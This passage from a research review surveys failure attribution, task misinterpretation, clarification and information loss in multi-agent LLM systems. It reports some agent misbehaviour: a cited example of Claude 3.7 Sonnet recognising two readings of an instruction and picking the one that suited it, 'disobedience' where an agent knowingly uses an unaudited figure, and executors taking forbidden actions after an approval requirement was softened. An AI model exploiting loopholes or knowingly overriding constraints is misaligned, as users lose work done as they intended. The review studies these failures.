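| Full trace, reference answer, and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace and reference answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace only | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Agents' outputs and reference answer, without their inputs or set-up | 54% | 17% |

The last row matters for step checks because many of them examine an agent's output without the messages and instructions it received. Knowing these inputs helps a checker tell whether the agent reasoned badly or reasoned well from bad information.

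Planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29% of the failures. In Magentic-One, where a central orchestrator directs fixed specialists, most of the decisive errors came early. The attribution method found only 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, but 52% of those in the last third. A poor plan may look reasonable until the work that depends on it fails.

Newer tests with longer runs are harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The paper's own method, the best of six compared, found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs would identify the right role about 40% of the time. On a set of 200 runs, the method found the exact step 30.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. People find this hard too.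 Two annotators who labelled the same run independently chose the same step only about 40% of the time.

In one of these runs, which resembles case A, an agent planning a trip misread nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. The error remained through planning, and repeated checks did not correct it, although they found and fixed a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities.

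The best attribution methods read a run selectively. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces back the steps that contributed to it, using assignments, changes of speaker, and recurring numbers or phrases. It gives the model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. On the long runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 21.8% of the faulty steps with this method. With the same prompt and the full text of every step, it found 17.9% and used more than twice as many tokens. On an older benchmark with shorter runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the method to find 46.2% of the faulty steps and 69.6% of the faulty agents. No one has yet tested whether correcting the identified step would make the run succeed.

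### When the subtask itself is wrong

A system that catches a bad output also has to decide what to redo. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a gate that sorts failures by origin. If the agent had good inputs but did the work badly, it tries again. If an earlier agent supplied a bad input, that agent runs again first. If the plan divided the task wrongly, the system rebuilds that part of the plan. A verifier that is given only a subtask and its output cannot detect a faulty plan.

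Suppose one user asks about fiscal years and another about calendar years, and the planner writes the same instruction for both, "find European revenue for 2024 and 2025." The retrieval agent returns the calendar-year figures, €80 million and €92 million, which are right for the second user and wrong for the first. The verifier receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for accepting one answer and rejecting the other. A stronger model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't include which kind of year each user asked about. It could point out that "2025" is ambiguous, but not if the planner had written "calendar 2025" for both users.

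The verifier therefore needs information from outside the subtask, such as the earlier instruction behind a suspect step. The method of Zhang, Feng and colleagues retrieves that instruction to judge whether the agent introduced the error or inherited it. Without this evidence, accuracy on the 200 runs fell from 28.0% to 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another option is the original request, which is usually short. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested separate critics that review a coding agent's work before the system accepts it. Every critic saw the original task. Adding a critic raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on tasks from Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, and raised total costs by at most 25%. Showing the critic the agent's full record as well added 29% to 43% to the critic's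 own cost and had mixed results. In one style of review, the gain rose from 6.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench but fell from 6.6 to 3.9 on SWE-Bench. The team recommends showing the critic the task and the agent's changes by default.

Those were single agents working from the same task description the critic saw. In a multi-agent system, the verifier would need the user's request alongside the planner's instruction. That would be enough to distinguish the two users in the example, and would add a few dozen tokens to each check. But a verifier that reads "how much did revenue grow?" and then sees two revenue figures may reject them for not answering the question, even though another agent was due to calculate the growth. To avoid such false rejections, the verifier would also need to see the plan.

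## Interpretation: whether an agent understood its task as intended

A verifier that has the user's request and the plan can check whether an agent took on the right task, as well as whether it did the task correctly. An interpretation failure occurs when an agent's reading of an instruction differs from what the writer meant by enough to change which outputs would be acceptable. Research on human conversation uses a similar standard. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes grounding, the process by which speakers reach an understanding, as "establishing mutual belief sufficient for current purposes".

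Suppose one agent has to find European revenue for fiscal 2024 and 2025, using only audited figures, and calculate the growth. It could go wrong in at least four ways.

| Error | What the agent does | Its reading of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Finds the right page but writes €48 million instead of €84 million | Right |
| Invalid inference | Divides the €9 million rise by €84 million and reports 10.7% | Right |
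| Disobedience | Sees that one figure is unaudited and uses it anyway | Right |
| Interpretation failure | Looks up calendar years | Wrong |

Disobedience is the hardest of these to tell apart from a misreading, because both can produce the same output. An agent that knows the user wants fiscal-year figures, but takes calendar-year ones because they are easier to find, returns the same figures as the agent in case A. Only its reasoning, or its answer to a question asked before it starts, could reveal the difference. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) includes an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood an ambiguous instruction well enough to list both readings, then chose the one that suited it better.

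### Hard cases

Some instructions have two reasonable readings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases with ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean saving something or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. If the writer meant "save" and the agent sends, the agent has misinterpreted the task, even though the wording is the main cause. There is no failure if the writer would have accepted either. Benchmarks tend to accept only one outcome. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently over repeated runs when the instructions spelled out the success criteria.

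A planner can also write the wrong instruction. If the user wants fiscal years and the planner writes "calendar 2025", an executor that looks up the calendar year has understood its instruction correctly, but the planner has misread the user. A checker therefore has to apply the definition to each link separately, first from user to planner and then from planner to executor. An executor that questions odd instructions could still help, but models may simply comply. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave code models correct and incorrect advice about a bug, and attributes lasting damage in the code to the models blindly following the incorrect advice.

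A wrong reading can be harmless. In one *AgentAbstain* case, Claude Opus took "finalize" to mean "save", the safer choice, without considering the alternative. An agent that confuses fiscal with calendar years will get the right figures for any company whose two years coincide. It makes sense to count this as an interpretation failure if the agent would also confuse them for a company whose years differ.

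Case A is a clear interpretation failure if the planner's instruction contained the word "fiscal", because the word has a settled meaning and the retrieval agent acted on a different one. If the planner left the word out, the retrieval agent did not misread the instruction, and the information was lost when the planner wrote the message.

### The missing record

To detect a misreading, a checker has to compare the agent's interpretation with what the instruction's writer meant. Often the only record of that meaning is the instruction itself, so the checker may misread it in the same way.

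Researchers avoid this problem by writing a complete request, giving the agent a vaguer version, and scoring its work against the complete one. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with three research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They first studied 176 cases in which researchers, after seeing an agent's answer, had rephrased their question to add something they had left out. The researchers added scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, for example by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers".

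Removing the scope or a precise term significantly lowered the answers' scores on the original question for most agents and benchmarks, but the share of citations that supported their claims barely changed. When all three kinds of detail were missing, that share rose 0.5 percentage points for one agent and fell 2.1 for another, and neither change was statistically significant. A citation check would therefore have given much the same result whether or not the report answered the intended question.

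The agents also drew less on the user's words when choosing search terms, and more often used terms that appeared in neither the question nor any document they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with assumptions from their training. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

These gaps were between a user and an agent. They can also arise between agents when a planner shortens a request, but then the checker usually has no complete version of the request to use.

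### AgentAsk: a question at the handoff

One remedy is to ask the sender what it meant while the system is still running. AgentAsk (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question before the message reaches the next agent.

The team began with an audit of 824 execution logs, in which annotators examined every message from one agent to another. Their agreement was high (0.84, where 1 is perfect). They sorted the errors into four types:

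- Signal corruption (36.8%): a wrong value enters the chain. A student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. The agent takes a quarter of the whole book and passes on "50 pages left" instead of 60.
- Data gap (29.1%): the message omits a detail. An agent plans a function that reads the first letter of a string, without saying what should happen if the string is empty.
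- Referential drift (27.3%): a name or symbol changes its meaning. In a puzzle about Easter eggs, Tank's second total is 20 less than his first, but the agent subtracts the 20 from Emma's first total. The final answer would be 200 eggs instead of 220.
- Capability gap (6.8%): the agent lacks the skill for the job. A 100-metre tree grows 10% a year, and the question is "how long" it has grown over two years. An economist agent answers "2 years", when the question's author wanted 21 metres.

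The percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often messages go wrong. They also don't show what share of errors came from misreadings, such as the agent misreading "remainder" and taking a quarter of the whole book, or the economist reading a badly worded question literally. Lin and colleagues sort errors by what is wrong with the message, and a misreading can produce several of these types.

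At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the user's query or the current subgoal, the sender, the receiver, the message and the recent history. It determines whether to send a question and, if so, which agent should get it (usually the sender) and what it should cover. In the book example, the question is whether "one quarter" refers to what remained after Monday, and the sender then corrects its message.

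Training has two stages. First, a stronger model labels logged messages with an error type, an addressee and a question, and AgentAsk learns to reproduce those labels. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own questions and receives rewards. For each handoff, the main reward is

+1 if it asks and no further question is needed

−1 if it asks and another question is needed

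0 if it doesn't ask

Training also penalizes the model for asking repeatedly, gives it a small bonus for the right format, and rewards it for a correct final answer. The reward for a correct answer gains weight as training goes on, so the model first learns to ask well-formed questions and then learns which ones help the system succeed.

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk, a 4-billion-parameter model, to four multi-agent frameworks that used GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics, knowledge and coding problems rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points. In the three frameworks with detailed figures, AgentAsk increased running time by 3% to 19% and cost by 3% to 10%, depending on the problem set. GPT-5 increased running time by 21% to 40% and cost by 18% to 44%.

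Most of the gain came from the second stage of training. In the MasRouter framework, the average gain was about 0.5 points after the first stage and 3.3 points after both. Using GPT-4o-mini, the agents' own model, as the questioner gave a gain of about 1.1 points.

These results show that a well-placed question can help, but the reason is less certain. A question such as "does 'one quarter' refer to the remainder?" reveals the right reading, and training on final answers rewards such hints. Some of the gain may therefore come from a second model helping to solve the problem, rather than from clarification. A control that only told the sender to recheck its message would help separate the two effects. The test problems also state everything the solver needs, so AgentAsk could usually work out the intended reading from the query. It couldn't do that for a detail only the user knows.

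### Debates that keep a wrong reading

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents can correct one another. Their debates had three to seven agents and usually lasted up to five rounds. The agents used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the team analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

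GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and suggested labels with supporting evidence. The team set six broad categories in advance and built the finer labels from these suggestions. A debate could receive several labels. To test the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the finer labels. They then applied the labels. Compared with the agreed human labels, the automatic ones had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer labels.

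The team also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong framing that persists after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Agreement before anyone has checked the answer | 20% | 71% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Reasoning or task understanding | 35% | 35% |
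| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

The categories of misreading and reasoning error overlap, so they don't show that misreadings ruin debates and reasoning errors don't. The reasoning category includes misread questions, which Pitre and colleagues found in 351 of the failed debates, or 11%. In another 98 debates, the agents worked from different interpretations. "Wrong framing" is broader than misreading, because it also covers a bad approach to a question that the agents understood.

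Part of the gap also follows from how the label is defined. It applies only if the group keeps its wrong framing after someone offers a correction or an alternative, and such a group will usually give a wrong answer.

The labelling procedure also differed between the two sets of debates. For failed debates, the prompt was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. For successful ones, the labelling model wasn't told the outcome and had to quote evidence for each error. This difference could inflate the figures for failed debates. Pitre and colleagues say they interpret only large gaps for this reason, and they warn against treating the labels as causes. The exact size of the gap in framing means little, but the gap is large enough that the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain all of it.

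The study's better causal evidence comes from comparisons that changed one feature of the system and kept the questions the same. Giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. It also reduced wrong framing, which suggests that many of the wrong framings were probably mistaken beliefs about the subject rather than misreadings of the question. Changing the number of agents, their roles or the hierarchy had no measurable effect on wrong framing. To test whether wrong framing causes failure, someone would have to correct it partway through and replay the debate, as Huang, Narechania and Sinha did with errors in other multi-agent runs.

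### What one agent knows about another

Some misunderstandings concern a colleague and not the wording of a task. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn such failures into test questions about what another agent knows or intends. They started from runs that MAST, an existing taxonomy of multi-agent failures, labels as misalignment between agents. A run qualified only if

- another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge,
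- the acting agent failed to take it into account,
- the record showed what a better action would have been, and
- someone could write a clear question and answer about it.

In one qualifying example, a supervisor agent provides account passwords when the Spotify agent needs an access token.

Only 39 of the 242 coded runs (16%) met all four conditions, and 28 of those 39 came from one framework running GPT-4o. Many of the other runs involved repetitive loops or conflicting settings, with no clear belief or intention to ask about. So it was usually impossible to isolate a misunderstanding about another agent, even with a full record and the knowledge that coordination had failed.

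ToMAS doesn't yet show how well agents track each other's knowledge. Ishfaq and Melo trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 39 questions and tested it on 28 others. It passed the same two as the untrained model because the training had hardly changed its weights. The scoring also measured only how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer, so a wrong answer could score well.

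### Asking before acting

Agents can ask when they are unsure of their task, but most rarely do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in seven versions. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools. Each combination of task version, model and harness ran three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

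The agents received no reply when they asked a question. To estimate what a reply would have done, the team replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result F of the same model and harness on the complete version:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and J is 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Success means finishing the work and keeping to all the constraints of the complete version.

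| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept the constraints | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
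| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is weak evidence of whether agents understood their task, because an agent can't misread a rule that nobody gave it. The runs with ambiguous constraints are more informative. In 39% of them, the agent finished the work but broke a constraint, which a check of the finished work alone would have missed.

If every agent had asked and received a complete answer, the formula would give a success rate of 76.5% in every row. The estimates are far lower because agents rarely asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. They seldom asked about constraints, perhaps because an unclear constraint doesn't stop them from working.

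Prompting a model to ask more questions doesn't ensure that it asks useful ones or asks only when needed. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question by how much the reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer. A separate reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. In *LHAW* (2026), a judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

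In a multi-agent system, an executor with a question about its task, such as whether "2025" means the fiscal or the calendar year, usually asks the planner. The planner can settle the question if it understood the user, but if it misread the user, it will confirm the mistake and the executor will proceed with more confidence. A question about the user's intention therefore has to go to the user, or at least to someone with the original request.

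### Restating the task

An agent can also say how it understands the task and wait for a reply before starting. People do this constantly in conversation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises the theory that a statement becomes common ground only once the speakers have enough evidence that they both understand and accept it. It also cites a 2024 finding that language models do less than people to establish common ground and tend to presume it exists.

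The closest test between agents is *GenCoord* (2026), in which two agents with private information divide up a job. One proposes a list of tasks for each of them, and they are committed only once the other accepts the proposal or submits a matching one. A match shows that both agents have the same list, but they could still understand an item on it differently.

A restatement should therefore use words that would differ between the possible readings. In case A, "I will find revenue for fiscal 2025" only repeats the instruction, so it doesn't show which dates the agent will use. If the agent instead writes "I will find revenue from 1 January to 31 December 2025", anyone who knows when the company's fiscal year ends can see the error.

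However, someone has to read the restatement. Some agents that Wen and colleagues tested stated their assumptions and carried on without waiting for a reply. In three of four conditions, their answers lost more quality than those of agents that noticed no gap. This gives no reason to think that an unanswered restatement helps, though it doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious.

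A program or second model can do part of the comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) checks translations from English into formal statements by testing whether each clause in one version has a counterpart in the other. According to the paper, translating a text back into its original language is an imperfect test of the first translation. Similarly, a model may repeat the word "fiscal" when restating its task and still look up the calendar year.

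### Comparing independent readings

Several models can read the same instruction separately and compare their interpretations before any of them starts work. Unlike majority voting, this method makes use of disagreement. Suppose again that a model reads "fiscal" as "calendar" in 70% of independent samples. The chance that five samples include both readings is

1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵ = 83%

If the model makes the mistake 95% of the time, the chance of catching it falls to 23%. The method therefore works best on instructions that readers interpret differently, and it misses most of the errors that nearly all of them make. Using different models should help if they tend to make different mistakes.

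*Beyond Single Models* (2025) tests a version of this in which three models debate whether an instruction is clear and, if it isn't, propose the best question to ask. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has one model write several interpretations, each with its own answer, so that the user can choose between them without another round of questions. An executor could similarly return both pairs of revenue figures, with their dates, to its planner, but the planner would still need to know which years the user wanted.

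## Handoffs: whether a message keeps what the next agent needs

Case B is a handoff failure because the writing agent is never told that one of its figures is unaudited. The table uses versions of case B to show five kinds of handoff failure.

| Kind of failure | Version of case B |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | The next step needs two numbers in named fields and gets a paragraph |
| Omission | The summary leaves out that one figure is unaudited |
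| Alteration | The summary describes both figures as audited |
| Loss of force | The summary mentions the missing audit but calls it a formality |
| Ignored message | The summary warns against calling the growth rate audited, and the writing agent does so anyway |

Every summary leaves something out, so a checker can't tell from the message alone whether an omission is harmful. Dropping the note would have been sensible if the user had not asked for audited figures.

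### Facts that never reach the next agent

Most experiments on lost information create conditions that make agents likely to lose it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) provides a rare count of such losses in ordinary work. Models had to build AI agents for business tasks, and an orchestrator delegated parts of the job to a sub-agent that saw only the orchestrator's instructions and the shared files. When a build got a required field name wrong, the researchers checked whether the orchestrator had never found the name, had found it but not passed it on, or had passed it on to a sub-agent that still got it wrong.

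In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name but left it out of every instruction. Of these, 24 were among the 42 builds of a compliance-review agent, whose specification had no separate section on its interface. Compliance builds where the orchestrator left out the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the other compliance builds. The team says most losses of context are hard to measure, so the true rate is probably higher.

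Delegation can also increase the evidence a system collects while reducing how much of it the lead agent can use. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), agents wrote reports from documents containing factual conflicts. Systems that had to delegate the reading gathered more evidence, but with all three models, most of the loss in conflict detection occurred between the documents the workers read and the evidence the lead agent received.

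Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured this kind of loss in customer checks at a bank. They tested 100 variants of five cases in three arrangements: a single agent that handled the whole case, a pipeline that passed it through intake, research and decision stages, and an orchestrator that assigned parts to subagents and read their written reports. The table shows how many facts discovered by an agent were lost, counting only those that had to cross two handoffs in the pipeline and orchestrator systems.

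| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent scores zero by definition, because it has no handoffs where information could be lost. With Qwen, the orchestrator's system found 26 of the relevant facts, compared with 16 for the single agent, but only four of the 26 remained after the handoffs.

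The losses led to opposite mistakes. In one case, a subagent found a hidden owner whom the bank should have screened, but the report omitted the owner, so the bank failed to escalate the case. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public role calls for closer checks) but a different date of birth and nationality. The report omitted those differences, so the bank escalated a case it should have cleared. Telling the deciding agent to be more cautious might help with the first mistake but would make the second more likely.

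These numbers are a weak guide to current systems. Both models are old, and the stronger one lost far less. Only 8 of 596 runs handled their case correctly in every respect. The test also searches messages for fixed tokens, so it may count some paraphrased facts as lost.

When a handoff omits information, every step can still look correct. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an insurance application with five warning signs, including an unverified sprinkler certificate and pending litigation. The underwriter receives a file with only one of them and approves the policy. Nothing in the file is false, and the required review took place. A more careful underwriter would have made the same decision, because the other four weren't in the file.

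### The words that limit a fact

Summaries lose some kinds of information much more than others. *Compositional Policy Violations* cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that facts which set the context for other facts fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one compression.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how well ordinary facts and the phrases that limit their use survive a handoff. They call these phrases boundary markers. Examples are "for the coordinator only", "not confirmed" and "do not include in the final report". They wrote 36 short scenarios, from fields such as scheduling and medical administration, with 72 markers and 37 facts that the next agent needed.

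A language model then scored each marker and fact in the handoff as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). Its labels matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 100. The survival score is the average of these scores, so a handoff that preserves one marker and weakens another scores 0.675.

With a limit of 25 words, marker survival was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. The ordinary facts scored at least 0.97 with all three models. Depending on the model, 25% to 39% of the markers disappeared entirely, while none of the ordinary facts did.

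The note in case B is most like a hedge such as "not confirmed". Under the same limit, hedges scored 0.48 with GPT-5 mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, while restrictions on who could receive a fact scored about 0.81 with both. The planner's instruction in case B was to write a short summary, and instructions of that kind put such a note at risk.

The team also tested five formats without the 25-word limit. The table gives the marker survival scores.

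| Format | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Free text with a mild length limit | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Free text with an instruction to keep markers | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The typed schema, which has named fields for facts, markers and context, did better than free text with DeepSeek but worse with the other two models. The template and the instruction to keep markers did better than the schema with all three models. A field for caveats evidently doesn't ensure that the sender fills it in well.

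The wording of a marker also affects whether the receiver obeys it. In a separate test, each handoff contained a private fact, and the team varied only the accompanying marker. The counts below show how many outputs, out of 48, revealed the fact in its original words or by a known alias.

| Marker | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" the fact | 6 | 5 |
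| The fact is confidential | 2 | 2 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 2 |

Naming what the receiver should keep private helped most. The instruction "use discretion" stayed in the message but did little to protect the fact.

Wang and colleagues recommend typed fields that list who may receive each fact. When they filled in these fields from the scenarios' answer key, neither GPT-5 mini nor DeepSeek leaked anything in 48 outputs. When they reversed the meaning of the fields, leaks rose to 44 for GPT-5 mini and 38 for DeepSeek. With 5% of the labels wrong, there were two or three leaks. Typed fields therefore work well when their content is right, but someone has to extract that content first, and models didn't do that reliably in the earlier test.

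A check that measures only leaks can show an improvement even as further handoffs lose more information. When each agent recalled only part of the previous message, GPT-5 mini's marker survival fell by another 0.38 between the first and third handoffs. But leaks sometimes became rarer, because later messages had dropped the private fact along with its marker.

### A requirement that becomes a remark

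A condition can also stay in a message but no longer restrict what the next agent may do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish semantic availability, meaning that the information is still there, from operational preservation, meaning that it still restricts the next agent.

In one example, a reviewer finds that a company can't send a summary to a vendor because security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

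Sun and colleagues describe a blocking condition with four fields:

- stop status: which action must wait
- prerequisite: what has to happen first
- authority: who can resolve the matter
- fallback: what the agent may do in the meantime

In case B, the sending agent could tell the writing agent not to present the growth rate as audited (stop status) until it has an audited figure (prerequisite). The user could also accept the unaudited figure (authority). Until either happens, the writing agent should report that one audited figure is missing (fallback). The word "unaudited" alone conveys none of this, although an agent that knew the user's request might work it out.

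The experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations and invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. In every episode, a reviewer with all the information first correctly identified the blocking condition. A model then wrote a handoff in one of several ways. Finally, an executor that could see the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, chose an action from a list.

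The table gives results for the direct handoff and six of the altered ones. A condition "lost its force" if the message turned it into a caveat, deferred it, omitted it, or dropped information needed to act on it.

| Handoff | Condition lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
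| Repeated reassurance that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Condition fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| A similar past case cited | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged nearly every message but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving approval to the next agent. In a separate comparison of summaries, light summarising damaged 25% of messages and led to no forbidden actions. Whether the executor takes a forbidden action is therefore a poor measure of how much information was lost in the handoff.

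The team designed these handoffs to weaken the condition, so the rates don't show how often this happens in normal use. The repeated compression was also simulated in a single model response, which contained both the sequence of stages and the final message. The executor was told to trust the message and not let caveats stop it, so turning a requirement into a caveat would lead to the forbidden action almost by design.

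The rate also varied widely between models. Across all handoffs, including direct ones, the condition lost its force in 70.4% of episodes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (thinking off) and 16.2% with Qwen3.5-397B. In a smaller set of episodes, the rate for GPT-5.4 (thinking off) was 2.9%.

### Repairing the message or changing the receiver

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. They either restored missing fields in the message or left the message as it was and changed the executor's instructions. The first column of numbers gives the share of messages in which the condition remained binding.

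| Change | Condition intact | Executor recognised it | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except stop status | 0% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except the prerequisite | 0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Prompt the executor to check authorisation | 4.7% | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Strictly require authorisation | 4.7% | 85.9% | 0% |

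The 100% follows from the team's definition, which counted a repaired message as intact only if it had restored all four fields. The finding is the change in the executor's response. Recognition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

The full repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback. Forbidden actions were still zero when the team left out the fallback and kept the original recommendation, so the replacement was not needed to reach that result.

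The authorisation prompt was almost as good at preventing forbidden actions, reducing them to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the messages were still damaged, the same share as before. A test of the executor's actions would have passed nearly every run without revealing the damage. Another agent that later read the same message without the prompt could still take the forbidden action. Sun and colleagues did not test this, but the executor's results without the prompt show the risk.

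For a single decision, telling an agent to stop matters more than telling it why. In another comparison, restoring only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. But an agent that knows only that it must stop may be unable to resolve the problem.

### Summaries written from other summaries

Sometimes the sender leaves out a detail because it cannot know that the detail matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, an operation succeeds only if two dials match the settings shown by two lamps and the agent has made another move first. The rules fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts when given such a statement of the rules, and in 0.6% without one.

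Liu compared a single agent, which played eight times and kept its whole history, with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played once and received only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before it. All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost when agents passed on only notes.

Two variations helped to find the cause. In the first, each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts and did as well as the agent with its own memory, so changing the agent did not itself hurt performance. In the second, each agent still received a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the whole record. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%.

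Most of the loss therefore came from writing each summary from the previous one. A writer who has seen only one attempt and a short note can't spot a rule that becomes apparent only over several attempts. Telling writers to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a list of confirmed and rejected ideas made little difference. Liu recommends rewriting a summary of unfinished work from the original record each time.

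Case B has a milder version of this problem. The planner did not tell the retrieval agent that the user required audited figures, so the retrieval agent had no reason to think its note mattered and left it out. A better summarising prompt for the retrieval agent would not have supplied the missing requirement.

### Sound messages that receivers ignore

The receiving agent may not use a message even if it is complete. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could continue unfinished work without undoing earlier decisions or repeating completed actions. In one type of task, an agent updates a customer's address before the handoff, and the receiver should not update it again.

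The team tested six models on 739 such tasks. The receiving agents got the full history, the most recent part of the transcript, or a structured note of the same length as that part. The note contained the relevant facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. Depending on the model, the agents met every requirement in 28–45% of tasks with the recent transcript, 37–52% with the structured note and 42–58% with the full history.

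Even with the full history, which omitted nothing, the best receiver missed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks. Most of these failures were small, as it met about 95% of the individual requirements on average. Missing information can't explain the failures, though some may have been mistakes in reasoning or reporting rather than neglect of the history.

Receiving agents can also trust a message too much. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied sub-agents that inherit everything their parent agent has written, including conclusions the parent has since replaced. A sub-agent may act on an old conclusion even though its evidence contains the right answer. In Hu's experiments, inheriting the full context harmed some of the smaller models.

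*Handoff Debt* (2026) describes a similar problem when one coding agent takes over from another. Some successors accepted their predecessor's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach without rechecking the code. The study therefore prompted successors to treat the handoff as evidence to verify. Agents seldom verify a peer's claims unless something requires it.

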